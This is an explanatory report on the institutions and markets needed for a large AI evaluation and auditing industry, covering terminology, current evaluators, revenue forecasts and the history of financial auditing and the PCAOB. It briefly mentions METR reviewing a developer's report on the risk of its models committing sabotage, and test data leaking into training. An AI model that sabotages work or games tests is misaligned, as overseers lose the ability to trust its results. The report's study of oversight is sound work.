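# Building the institutions and markets for a large AI evaluation industry

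## What AI evaluation is and who does it now

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do, what they tend to do and how often they fail. The companies that build the systems do most of this testing. A small group of outsiders does the rest. It consists of a few government institutes, some non-profit laboratories, software start-ups, and firms from older fields of checking, such as accounting and product certification.

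Other industries rely far more on outside checks. An accounting firm checks a listed company's books, and an independent laboratory tests a child's toy for the US market. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and they want private auditors to close the gap. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test AI systems or could sell audits of them, so their employers could benefit from more auditing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers other proposals for some form of independent check, including state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. The most ambitious version of the idea is an evaluation industry as large as financial auditing or product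 certification.

### One product, four kinds of check

Callboard is a hypothetical product that a small company sells to doctors' surgeries. Patients write in with their symptoms, and Callboard sorts each message into one of three categories: ambulance, appointment today, or advice for home. The company rents the AI model inside Callboard from a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

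An *evaluation* of Callboard has three parts: tasks, a way to score them and a summary measure. The tasks might be 400 patient messages, 80 of which describe an emergency. Three doctors agree in advance on the right pile for each message, and Callboard earns a point whenever it picks the same one. The summary measure combines the points into one number. Suppose Callboard gets 374 of the 400 right, or 93.5 per cent, but misses six of the emergencies and tells those very sick people to wait. A rival that scored 92 per cent overall but missed only one emergency would be a much better product, but its advantage would show only if emergencies were counted separately. Eighty emergencies is also a small sample, so Callboard's true miss rate could be anywhere between about 3.5 and 15 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence.

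This is the easy case, because each message has one right answer. If Callboard also writes the patient a reply, there is no single right answer to check it against. The evaluators then write a rubric listing what a good reply must contain, and people or another AI model use it to grade the replies. These graders can be wrong too. The test messages may also have leaked into the model's training data, which inflates the score, or they may be tidier than what a frightened patient types. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what their makers want to measure.

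An *audit* is a systematic check by an independent party of whether an organisation or system meets stated criteria, and it ends in a written opinion. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the official vocabulary for this kind of work from two international standards bodies, makes explicit that the criteria come first. Suppose the company behind Callboard has promised to rerun the emergency test before every update and to let a doctor veto any release. An auditor reads the release records, interviews the doctor, picks ten updates and looks for the test results. The auditor might find that two of the ten went out untested, which no number of patient messages would have revealed.

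Conversely, a company with perfect records can sell a system that misses emergencies. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a group that campaigns for government-approved private checkers, contrasts auditing a company's paperwork with "crash-testing" its product, and prefers the crash test. Brundage and colleagues want the term "frontier AI audit" to cover both. Such an audit checks a developer's claims and evaluates its systems and practices, and it relies on access to non-public information. They add that an audit of a company like Callboard's would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the frontier model its system is built on.

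*Certification* is a formal statement by an independent third party that a product, process or organisation meets a standard, which is a published document that sets out what to check, how, and what counts as passing. A test score or an audit opinion is not enough. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, explains that testing, inspection and audits produce evidence, and somebody then has to review it, decide whether the product meets the requirements, and formally attest to the decision. When a manufacturer does this for its own product, the结果 is a "supplier's declaration" rather than certification. These declarations are common where a failure would do little harm or where penalties and recalls work well.

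Suppose that a standard for medical sorting systems allowed them to miss at most 2 per cent of emergencies. Callboard missed 7.5 per cent, so it would fail. Even if it had caught all 80 emergencies in the test, it could not have qualified, because its true miss rate could still have been nearly 4 per cent. A serious standard would therefore have to set the size of the test as well as the pass mark. It would also need rules for the repeat checks, known as surveillance, that keep a certificate valid. Surveillance is harder for software than for appliances such as kettles. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

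*Accreditation* is a formal finding by an authoritative body that an evaluator or certifier is competent and impartial. The accreditor examines the laboratory's staff, methods and independence from clients, not Callboard itself. Carnahan and Phelps describe a hierarchy, with one international standard for testing laboratories, another for product certifiers and a third for accreditors. Accreditors are at the top, so they declare their own conformity, and some submit to peer review. Accreditation differs from licensing, which is permission from the state that an evaluator must have to do the work.

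*Assurance* is the general name for evaluations, audits and certification that give other people grounds to trust a claim.

### First, second and third parties

First-party checking is testing by Callboard's maker, or by a consultant working under the maker's control. A surgery that tries Callboard before buying it does second-party checking, because it has an interest in using the product. A third party is neither the maker nor its customer.

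People disagree about whether an evaluator paid by the developer counts as a third party. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an independent laboratory is a third party even if Callboard's maker pays it. The glossary in *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) instead classes an auditor with a contract with the client as a second party and only a reviewer without one as a third party, though the paper concedes that the boundary blurs in practice. A set of NIST training slides follows the ISO/IEC scheme but adds, in brackets, that third parties "do have a financial interest" in the assessment. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six US companies have promised the White House they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors could be third parties under the ISO/IEC definition but would be second parties under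 the one in *Going pro?*. The ISO/IEC usage is the established one in product testing. Under it, "third party" means that the checker is neither the developer nor the customer, regardless of who paid.

The rest of the vocabulary is also unsettled. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the accounting-software company Caseware advises against the phrase "AI audit", because it sounds much like an ordinary financial audit in which the auditor uses AI. "Assurance" is risky too, because in many places it is a regulated term. Caseware calls its own product an "evaluation report". Accountants have a commercial reason to care, since the magazine argues that they should get this work, but the confusion is real. Groves and colleagues note that people often use "audit" and "assurance" as synonyms, and they reserve "certification" for the competence of individual professionals.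 The Center for Democracy and Technology uses "third-party assessment" to cover assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying. A workshop of Stanford, MIT and Princeton researchers asked for better terminology, among other things, according to Princeton CITP, the university's technology-policy centre. When a surgery reads "independently audited" in a brochure, the phrase could refer to an afternoon of trial questions or to two months of interviews and records.

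### The chain from buyer to consequence

A check changes something only if other people act before and after it. For example, US rules require certification for radio transmitters, such as the one in a Wi-Fi router, so manufacturers have a reason to pay for a check even if they don't want one. A private certification firm decides whether the device meets written requirements. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the government regulator, approves these firms and sets rules for how they sample products already on the market. The firms report their findings to the FCC each year and must include the follow-up action for any sample that failed.

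That makes five links: a buyer with a reason to ask for an evaluation, a standard, an evaluator, a body that checks the evaluator, and someone who acts on the result. The buyer is often the manufacturer rather than the user, and it buys the evaluation because a regulator, an insurer or a large customer insists on one.

The links depend on one another. A laboratory without a standard has to invent its own pass mark, and clients can then choose the laboratory with the most lenient one. If nobody checks the laboratories, a careless one can undercut a careful one on price while issuing certificates that look the same. The last link, acting on the results, is easy to forget, but a failed test protects nobody if it has no consequences. US law requires independent testing of children's products, and Carnahan and Phelps list that testing alongside civil and criminal penalties, surveillance of imports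 and a recall system.

### Who evaluates AI in late 2026

*Developers' own teams* test models before release and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's behaviour and risks. They also bring in outsiders. Some challenge the developers' conclusions. Others, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supply expertise or extra staff during busy periods, which is useful but does not provide an independent check.

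*Government institutes* get earlier access than most. Brundage and colleagues credit the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. Recent coverage, including Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), calls what appears to be the same organisation the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI is in a weak state. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a tiny division with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research, and according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

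*Non-profits* do much of the best-known independent evaluation. METR, which measures what advanced models can do, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count that review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four proposed confidence levels.

*Software start-ups* sell tools and test results to companies that want to know which model suits their task. Liao (2025), in *Why eval startups fail*, reported having seen none succeed outside safety evaluations, and Muppidi, in *Revenue Lags at AI Evaluation Startups*, found that sales were weak. One likely reason for these difficulties is that OpenAI and Google now build evaluation tools into the platforms their customers already use, as Sacra's *Product Bundling Shrinks Standalone Evals* describes.

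*Accounting and cybersecurity firms* are entering AI evaluation from related fields. According to the Journal of Accountancy, EY, one of the largest accounting firms, is adapting the reports that accountants already write on whether a software supplier keeps its customers' data secure. Cybersecurity firms have long sold penetration testing, in which a client pays experts to break into its systems. The equivalent for AI is red teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce harmful output.

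*Testing, inspection and certification (TIC) companies*, such as UL Solutions, check electrical goods, factories and many other things against standards. They already have laboratories and accreditations, and they routinely issue certificates. Their most obvious way into AI is to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Certification shows that the organisation's management meets the standard, but it doesn't measure how many emergencies Callboard misses.

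### The missing links

AI has evaluators, but when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Those with more access worked under private contracts. Participation was voluntary, and developers had a large say in the timing, scope and publication of the results.

The other links are even weaker. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, traces demand for outside checks to regulation, liability or market expectations in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, and finds that demand falls well short of what the checks are worth. Standards for testing frontier models are new. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still calling for a programme to accredit frontier AI auditors and for a government-backed "auditor of auditors". The consequences in the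 proposals that Fathom compares range from government power to block a dangerous model to a purely advisory role.

People also disagree about who should build the AI evaluation industry. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and that no single institution should control the checking of AI. But their paper also cites Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose collapse exposed failed audits, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. That warning applies to frontier AI, where auditors would have only a few large clients to serve.

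## How large the industry is and what hundreds of billions would require

Audits of a few frontier developers could not support an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. Gartner, a market-research firm, forecast in November 2026 that the world would spend $51 billion on generative AI models in 2027. Even if developers gave all of it to evaluators, it would cover only about a quarter of $200 billion. Most of the money would have to come from the far more numerous companies that build AI into their products and operations, such as the maker of Callboard.

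The usual argument for expecting a very large AI evaluation industry compares AI with other sectors. AI is spreading into most of the economy, and its failures are costly and hard for buyers to see. Other sectors with such failures support very large checking industries, so AI should eventually support one too. Fathom argues along these lines in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* and cites the size of the testing, inspection and certification (TIC) industry as proof of how large such a market can become.

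### The argument from older industries

The spread of AI is the easiest part to accept. Gartner expects total AI spending to grow by 47.5 per cent in 2027, to about $4 trillion, but 59 per cent of that is infrastructure, such as servers and chips. Commenting on an earlier forecast in May 2026, Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock said that technology companies and the owners of the largest data centres had driven spending so far, and that other businesses had "yet to really flex their spending potential". Spending is also concentrated by country and sector. Oxford Economics' *The AI share of enterprise tech budgets is set to rise sharply* puts the US at about 58 per cent of the world total in 2025, and lists finance, professional services and IT as the leading sectors. An evaluation industry would therefore begin with banks and consultancies, and reach the rest of the economy later, if at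 all.

Failures are probably hard to see. A surgery that uses Callboard sees three tidy piles of messages, and finds out that an emergency was in the wrong pile only when the patient gets worse. In Fathom's *The Missing Layer*, Girish Nadkarni, who runs AI at the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York, describes using AI graders, human sign-off and measured error rates, and still not knowing when a tool will first be wrong. Dave Garland, an investor in property technology, complains in the same piece that his industry carries all the liability for systems it can't fully audit. Fathom campaigns for independent checking and some of its interviewees sell it, so the sample isn't neutral, but the problem they describe is real.

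But hidden failures also hold the market back, which the comparison tends to leave out. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a summary of the consultancy's work for the UK government, lists "information asymmetries" among four barriers to growth. A buyer who can't see a risk has little reason to pay for a check on it. Bad checks can be hard to spot too. Garland dismisses any paid-for badge as marketing if the firm that issued it merely rubber-stamped a limited demonstration.

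The weakest step in the argument is the inference from hidden failures to a large private industry, because it draws only on sectors where such an industry grew. Ordinary business software has been opaque and failure-prone for decades, and most of it still reaches customers without an outside certificate. An international scheme called the Common Criteria does certify the security of IT products, but the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a survey in which certification took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. Governments deal with some other hidden dangers themselves. Drug regulators, for example, employ their own scientists to review new medicines. Toys and company accounts have large private checking industries partly because the law requires someone to buy the checks.

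Fathom concedes that the comparison has limits. Auditors examine a fixed set of books and product testers examine objects that behave the same way each day, but AI systems keep changing. This could mean more work for evaluators, because each system needs repeated checks, or less, because a certificate that expires within weeks is worth less to the company paying for it.

### How big the older industries are

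Fathom values the TIC industry at "over $400 billion" but gives no source. Other estimates start at about €300 billion. These totals usually include checks that manufacturers and governments carry out themselves, so they overstate what independent firms earn. If 40 per cent of a $400 billion total were in-house work, for example, independent firms would earn $240 billion. That would still be a very large industry, but it reached that size by checking physical goods, factories, ships and buildings across the whole world economy.

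External auditing is harder to size because the big accounting networks report audit together with other assurance services, and thousands of small partnerships publish no accounts. A large listed company typically spends well under 1 per cent of its revenue on its audit. Auditing became a big industry because the law requires many companies to buy this fairly cheap service every year.

### What AI evaluation earns today

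Commercial reports put the market at roughly $2 billion to $3 billion a year. The Business Research Company's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Evaluation Platform Global Market Report 2026* gives $1.86 billion for 2025 and $2.36 billion for 2026, and forecasts $6.24 billion for 2030. Other publishers measure a related category, "AI trust, risk and security management", which also includes software for governing and protecting AI systems. Global Market Insights puts it at $2.04 billion in 2024. MarketsandMarkets puts it at $3.09 billion in 2026, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Market for securing AI set to balloon to $11.61 billion by 2031*.

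These reports are weak evidence. The Business Research Company charges at least $4,490 for its full report and doesn't explain in its public summary how it reached its numbers. It defines revenue to include grants and donations. It names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic as major companies in the market but doesn't say how much of their income it counts. Worse, the software subsegments it lists are recommendation engines, customer analytics, personalisation, campaign management and pricing. None of these evaluates an AI model, and the list looks copied from a report on marketing software.

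Market estimates depend as much on how a category is labeled as on the facts. MarketsandMarkets' *AI Model Risk Management Market* (2024) values that category at $5.7 billion in 2024. That is nearly twice the same firm's 2026 figure for trust, risk and security management, which sounds like the broader category. Forecasts for AI security in 2030 range from about $8 billion by the research firm Dell'Oro to $60 billion in Morningstar's *Cybersecurity Landscape Report 2026*.

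Company sales figures are better evidence, and the ones that have leaked are small. The Information reported that Weights & Biases, a start-up, had annualised revenue of $50 million in December 2024. Weave, its product for testing and evaluating AI models, supplied 2 per cent of that, or about $1 million, after less than a year on sale. These figures are two years old and cover one young product, so sales may have grown a great deal since. They still show how easily a market report can mislead, because The Business Research Company lists the purchase of Weights & Biases, for about $1.4 billion, among the notable deals in the evaluation market, although evaluation brought in only 2 per cent of the company's revenue.

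### The UK government's estimates

The most carefully documented estimates come from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its November 2024 report, *Assuring a responsible future for AI*, counted 524 firms in the UK's AI assurance market, which together employed about 12,600 people and produced £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA). GVA is a firm's sales minus the cost of the goods and services it buys in, so it is smaller than revenue and only roughly comparable with the dollar figures above.

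Only 84 of these 524 firms specialise in AI assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion of the GVA. The others are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that adopted assurance in-house. The 2025 roadmap describes third-party firms as "a relatively small portion" of the market. It also gives the number of UK assurance firms as 524 in one place and 161 in another, without explaining the difference.

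DSIT's two forecasts for 2035 rest on different assumptions. The 2024 report gives £6.53 billion, which Frontier Economics calculated by assuming that growth would continue at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many barriers remained. The 2025 roadmap gives "over £18.8 billion" if barriers to AI adoption come down, but does not show the calculation. The market was £1.01 billion in 2024, so it would have to grow by about 18 per cent a year to reach the lower figure and about 30 per cent to reach the higher one. The higher figure would also make AI assurance almost five times as large as the UK's mature cybersecurity assurance business, which DSIT values at nearly £4 billion.

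A crude calculation turns these forecasts into world figures. The UK had about 8.5 per cent of the global cybersecurity market in 2022. If it had the same share of AI assurance in 2035, the world total would be about £77 billion on the lower forecast and £220 billion on the higher one. DSIT believes that the UK has more than its proportional share of AI assurance, which would make both totals too high. So even the higher official forecast implies a world market only just in the hundreds of billions by 2035, under a definition that includes AI developers.

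### Where the $276 billion forecast comes from

One published forecast has the industry reaching that size much sooner. In *Assuring growth*, a briefing that urges the UK to invest in the field, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) cite numbers from Juniper Ventures, an investment firm, showing that the market for "AI assurance technology" could grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), an academic paper, repeats the $276 billion figure as the value of "AI de-risking", and readers could easily mistake it for an independent estimate.

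Juniper has a financial interest in the answer. It invests exclusively in AI assurance, according to DNV, a certification company that put $2.5 million into Juniper's second fund. The definition also covers far more than evaluation, including techniques for making AI systems pursue their developers' goals, hardware and cybersecurity for data centres, tools for marking AI-generated content, auditing, and risk management. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways acknowledge that the category includes technologies that do not yet exist.

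The forecast requires the market to more than double every year for seven years. At a steady growth rate, it would reach about $14 billion in 2026. Commercial estimates for that year are much lower, at $2.4 billion for evaluation platforms and $3.1 billion for trust, risk and security management. Gartner's forecast for "securing AI", meaning tools that protect AI systems, implies about $2.8 billion. The three add up to a little over $8 billion, with no allowance for overlap. The definitions don't match exactly, but nothing in the published figures suggests that the market is on course for $276 billion.

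### The arithmetic of $200 billion

A simple formula shows what an industry of this size would need:

third-party revenue = AI spending × share spent on evaluation × share bought outside

Suppose the world spends $2.5 trillion a year on AI and companies buy 60 per cent of their evaluation from outside firms. For those firms to earn $200 billion a year, evaluation would have to make up 13.3 per cent of all AI spending. At that rate, if Callboard's maker spent £1 million a year on AI, it would spend about £133,000 of that on evaluation and pay £80,000 of the evaluation money to outside firms.

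The $2.5 trillion is Gartner's January 2026 forecast for that year. Gartner has since raised it twice, to $2.59 trillion in May and $2.75 trillion in November. ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site, reprinted the full November table, which puts 2027 spending at $4.05 trillion, or $1.65 trillion without infrastructure. The smaller figure may be the better base, because AI evaluators test models and products and have little to do with servers. The infrastructure total may also count some money twice, because it includes both servers and the cloud services that run on them.

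| AI spending | Share bought outside | Share evaluation must take to reach $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 trillion (2026, January forecast) | 60% | 13.3% |
| $2.75 trillion (2026, November forecast) | 60% | 12.1% |
| $4.05 trillion (2027) | 90% | 5.5% |
| $4.05 trillion (2027) | 60% | 8.2% |
| $4.05 trillion (2027) | 30% | 16.5% |
| $1.65 trillion (2027, without infrastructure) | 60% | 20.2% |
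| $1.65 trillion (2027, without infrastructure) | 30% | 40.3% |

The 60 per cent is an assumption, and a generous one if the UK, with its small third-party sector, is any guide.

Even 5.5 per cent is high next to comparable spending. The Business Research Company's $2.36 billion is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of AI spending in 2026. ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030* describes Dell'Oro's forecast for securing and validating AI systems, which comes to about 2 per cent of the $400 billion that businesses could be spending on AI by then. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* forecasts that spending on governance software will reach $15.8 billion in 2030, or 7 per cent of spending on AI software. That share is higher, but it is measured against a small estimate of total AI software spending.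 Seven per cent of the $649 billion that Gartner forecasts for AI software in 2027 would be $45 billion, almost three times what Forrester forecasts for governance software in 2030.

Older kinds of checking give a similar range. Audit fees are well under 1 per cent of a large company's revenue, far below the share required in the formula. Cybersecurity takes a few per cent of IT budgets. Gartner expects total IT spending to reach $6.37 trillion in 2026. Spending $200 billion on AI evaluation would be about 3 per cent of that, similar to the share spent on cybersecurity, which nearly every company has to buy. Software testing can take a much larger share of a development budget, but a company's own engineers do much of that work, which lowers the last term in the formula.

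If evaluation took 2 per cent of AI spending in 2027 and outside firms did 60 per cent of it, they would earn about $49 billion, or $20 billion if infrastructure is left out. Tens of billions is therefore a defensible target for a mature industry at the 2027 level of AI spending, and many times what evaluators earn now. Hundreds of billions would require much more AI spending, a much larger share for evaluation, or both. At a 5 per cent share, AI spending would have to reach $6.7 trillion, which would take two more years of growth at Gartner's 2027 rate. At 2 per cent, it would have to reach $16.7 trillion, which would take about four more years at that rate. Such growth is possible, but most of the recent increase in AI spending has gone on infrastructure.

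### Cheap tests, in-house teams and what revenue measures

Automation could keep revenue down even if the amount of testing grows a lot. Once someone has written Callboard's 400 test messages and agreed the answers, running them again costs very little. If the price of a test fell by 90 per cent, evaluators would have to sell ten times as many to earn the same revenue. But the industry could hardly reach $200 billion without automation. The UK's AI assurance firms produce about £80,000 of GVA per worker, and at a similar rate an industry that size would need around a million people or more.

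Evaluators reply that running the test is the cheap part. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she has to work out with every client what would count as a good result. Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI said that agents, AI systems that carry out chains of actions, are very difficult to test in a repeatable way. Both difficulties are reasons for high prices for now. But Chowdhury and Brown also want common standards, partly so that evaluators can stop starting from scratch each time, and such standards would bring prices down. Cheaper tests might also lead companies to check many products that they now ignore. No one knows whether the extra volume would make up for the lower price.

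Developers may also keep the work in-house. They know their systems better than any outsider, and the UK roadmap reports that assurance firms struggle to get the information they need from clients. Nadkarni would bring in external auditors for high-risk decisions, but thinks it would be unworkable to use them for every application of AI. But in-house teams can't provide independence, and the roadmap notes that the public cares as much about who does the checking as about how they do it. Outside firms can therefore sell independent evaluations where a customer, an insurer or a regulator won't rely on the developer's own, but have a much smaller market everywhere else.

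A more basic objection is that revenue does not measure safety. An industry could earn $200 billion from duplicated paperwork and paid-for badges. The UK roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. A cheap automated test that caught every emergency Callboard misses would do a lot of good but add almost nothing to the industry's revenue.

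Supporters of a large industry can fairly argue that checking thousands of products takes money for staff, laboratories and research. A field that earns $2 billion a year can't examine much of an economy that spends more than a thousand times as much on AI. Revenue is a reasonable guide to how much checking evaluators could do, but to find out whether the checking works, a health service would have to compare how many emergencies systems like Callboard miss before and after it starts paying for evaluations.

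## How financial auditing was built

Financial auditing, the checking of a company's accounts by outside accountants, has the parts that AI evaluation lacks. The law requires companies to buy audits, independent boards write the standards, a regulator inspects the auditors, and investors and courts act on the results. The US took about a century to build this system and added most of its parts after scandals.

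### From voluntary audits to a legal duty

The first customers for financial audits were investors who lived far from the companies they owned. In the 1840s British railways raised money from thousands of shareholders who could not inspect the books, and some railways, notably those run by George Hudson, paid dividends out of capital instead of profit. After Hudson's fall in 1849, a professional accountant, William Deloitte, examined the Great Western Railway's accounts for its shareholders. British savers later put money into American railways and breweries, and British accountants followed them. The London firm Price Waterhouse opened a New York office in 1890.

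State licensing began in 1896, when New York created the title of certified public accountant. By the early 1920s every state had a similar law. A licence showed that its holder was qualified, but nobody routinely checked the holder's later work.

By the late 1920s most companies on the New York Stock Exchange bought audits, although no federal law required them to. This precedent is encouraging for anyone who hopes for a voluntary market in AI evaluation, but each company largely decided how much its auditor examined and how much the public saw. After the crash of 1929, Congress took those decisions away from companies. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies that sold new securities to the public to file accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which later required audited annual accounts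 from listed companies.

At a hearing in 1933, senators raised the idea of giving the work to government auditors. Arthur Carter, who led the New York accountants' society, argued for private firms. When Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience." The private firms got the work, and the profession largely supervised itself for almost 70 years.

### Standards for audits and standards for accounts

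The McKesson & Robbins fraud, exposed in 1938, showed how little an audit could involve. The drug company's president, a convicted swindler living under a false name, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, including stocks of drugs. Price Waterhouse had audited the company for years without checking the stock in its warehouses or writing to the customers who supposedly owed it money. Normal practice required neither step, and the auditors had mostly followed normal practice, so harsher punishment for careless auditors would have done little good. In 1939 the accountants' professional body made both steps standard and set up a committee to write auditing rules.

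Auditing standards cover what the auditor must do, while accounting standards cover how the company must measure what it reports, such as when a sale counts as revenue. Committees of the accountants' professional body wrote both until 1973. That year, after critics complained that the committee in charge of accounting rules was too close to the audit firms and their clients, an independent private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, took over the accounting standards. Auditors therefore can't make their own work easier by loosening the rules for measuring profit.

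### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In the late 1970s, after another run of corporate scandals, the large audit firms began to review one another's work every three years. The collapse of Enron, an energy company that had used partnerships to keep debts off its balance sheet, showed that these reviews were unreliable. In November 2001, Enron lowered the profits it had previously reported by nearly $600 million, and a month later it was bankrupt. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest firms, which in 2000 had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other work. Around the time of the bankruptcy, Deloitte reviewed Andersen's quality controls and gave them a clean report.

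In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, had lost its clients and collapsed. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually wary of regulators, accepts that self-regulation had failed to detect or prevent massive fraud.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to write auditing standards for listed companies. The Act also made auditors report on larger companies' internal controls, the procedures that keep accounts accurate, such as having a second person approve each payment. *Governance Outlook*, published by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), credits several other parts of the Act with improving audits,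 including the rule that managers personally certify the accounts.

### How the PCAOB works

The PCAOB is a private corporation with public powers. The SEC appoints its five members and approves its rules and budget.

An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit a US-listed company. Registration gives the board power over firms, because a firm that loses its registration can no longer audit these companies.

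The board then inspects the firm every year if it has more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years otherwise. Inspectors choose a sample of finished audits, mostly ones that look risky, and usually read only the riskier parts of each file. They check whether the auditor collected enough evidence to support its opinion, but they don't repeat the audit.

The firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to object. Once the board has settled the text, the firm has up to 30 days to ask the SEC to review it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) describes this procedure in detail. Part I.A of the published report lists the audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The latest report on KPMG lists 8 of 64 audits. The PCAOB (2026) cautions in that report that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's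 accounts were wrong. In most cases it means the auditor hadn't done enough work to know whether the accounts were right.

The PCAOB at first keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality-control system confidential. If the firm does not fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months, the board publishes the criticisms, as it did with one firm in March 2026.

For serious failures, the board can fine a firm, revoke its registration or bar individual accountants. It brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025 and imposed about $17.6 million in penalties, half the previous year's total, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

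Most of the money comes from a compulsory levy. *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reports that the levy for 2026 is $306.0 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million and brokers $25.7 million. A company that dislikes the inspectors' findings can't withhold its share. The board also gets no money directly from Congress, as CFA Institute's *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025) stresses. SEC chairman Paul Atkins views the arrangement less favorably, and his *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026) describes the levy as functioning as a tax on companies and brokers.

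### The attempt to abolish the board

Congress nearly abolished the PCAOB in 2025. On 22 May the House passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that would have closed the board and moved its work to the SEC. A Senate draft in June would also have abolished it and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees* (2025), stopped the SEC from raising fees to pay for the extra work. The plan failed because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it changed policy rather than the budget, so it would need 60 votes instead of a simple majority, as Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* explains.

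The board survived but changed direction. Its chair, Erica Williams, left under pressure in July 2025. The SEC then replaced most of the members and appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chair. He is a retired senior auditor from EY, one of the firms the board inspects. The board's 2026 budget fell by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay fell by 52 per cent. In November 2026 the board approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about 12 per cent less than the 2025 budget.

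The PCAOB has also proposed dropping several requirements from 2024, including one for the largest firms to bring in an outside expert on their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It plans to close the office that represents investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Under its new five-year strategy, it will concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm. Supporters call this getting back to basics, and a regulator can waste money on trivial paperwork. But thin evidence behind an audit opinion does no visible harm until the company fails, so a regulator that waits for financial damage will often act too late.

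The levy was meant to make the PCAOB independent. It protected the board from annual bargaining in Congress but not from the SEC, which controls the board's membership and the size of the levy. Anyone designing a similar body for AI evaluators would face the same problem.

### Do inspections improve audits?

Inspection costs money and annoys auditors, who told researchers that many findings reflect differences of professional judgement. In their study of internal-control audits, DeFond and Lennox (2017) write that earlier research had generally found little sign that inspections improved US audits. One reason is that the PCAOB inspects every firm that audits US listed companies, which leaves no uninspected American firms for comparison.

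DeFond and Lennox avoided this problem by using what the inspectors wrote. If inspections work, an audit firm should change its behaviour more after a harsh report than after a mild one. The working version of their paper, *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2015), covers 13,933 auditors' reports on companies' internal controls for 2010 to 2013. They measured the share of a firm's inspected audits in which inspectors had criticised its work on internal controls. They then measured how often the firm gave clients an adverse opinion, a formal finding of a serious weakness, before its next inspection report. They allowed for lasting differences between firms and for trends over time.

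The predicted chance of an adverse opinion rose from 2.0 per cent after a mild report (2.7 per cent of inspected audits criticised) to 5.2 per cent after a harsh one (38.5 per cent). Harsh reports also led to more adverse opinions where they were warranted, at companies whose accounts later turned out to contain material errors, so auditors were probably not just becoming more pessimistic to please the inspectors. Criticism of other parts of an audit had no such effect. Audit fees rose as well, which suggests that the firms did more work.

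The study is good evidence that auditors respond to specific criticism, but it also shows that they still missed a lot. In 2013, after three years of tougher inspections, the four largest firms gave adverse opinions on controls to only 9.0 per cent of clients whose accounts were materially wrong, up from 3.8 per cent in 2010, and clean opinions to the rest.

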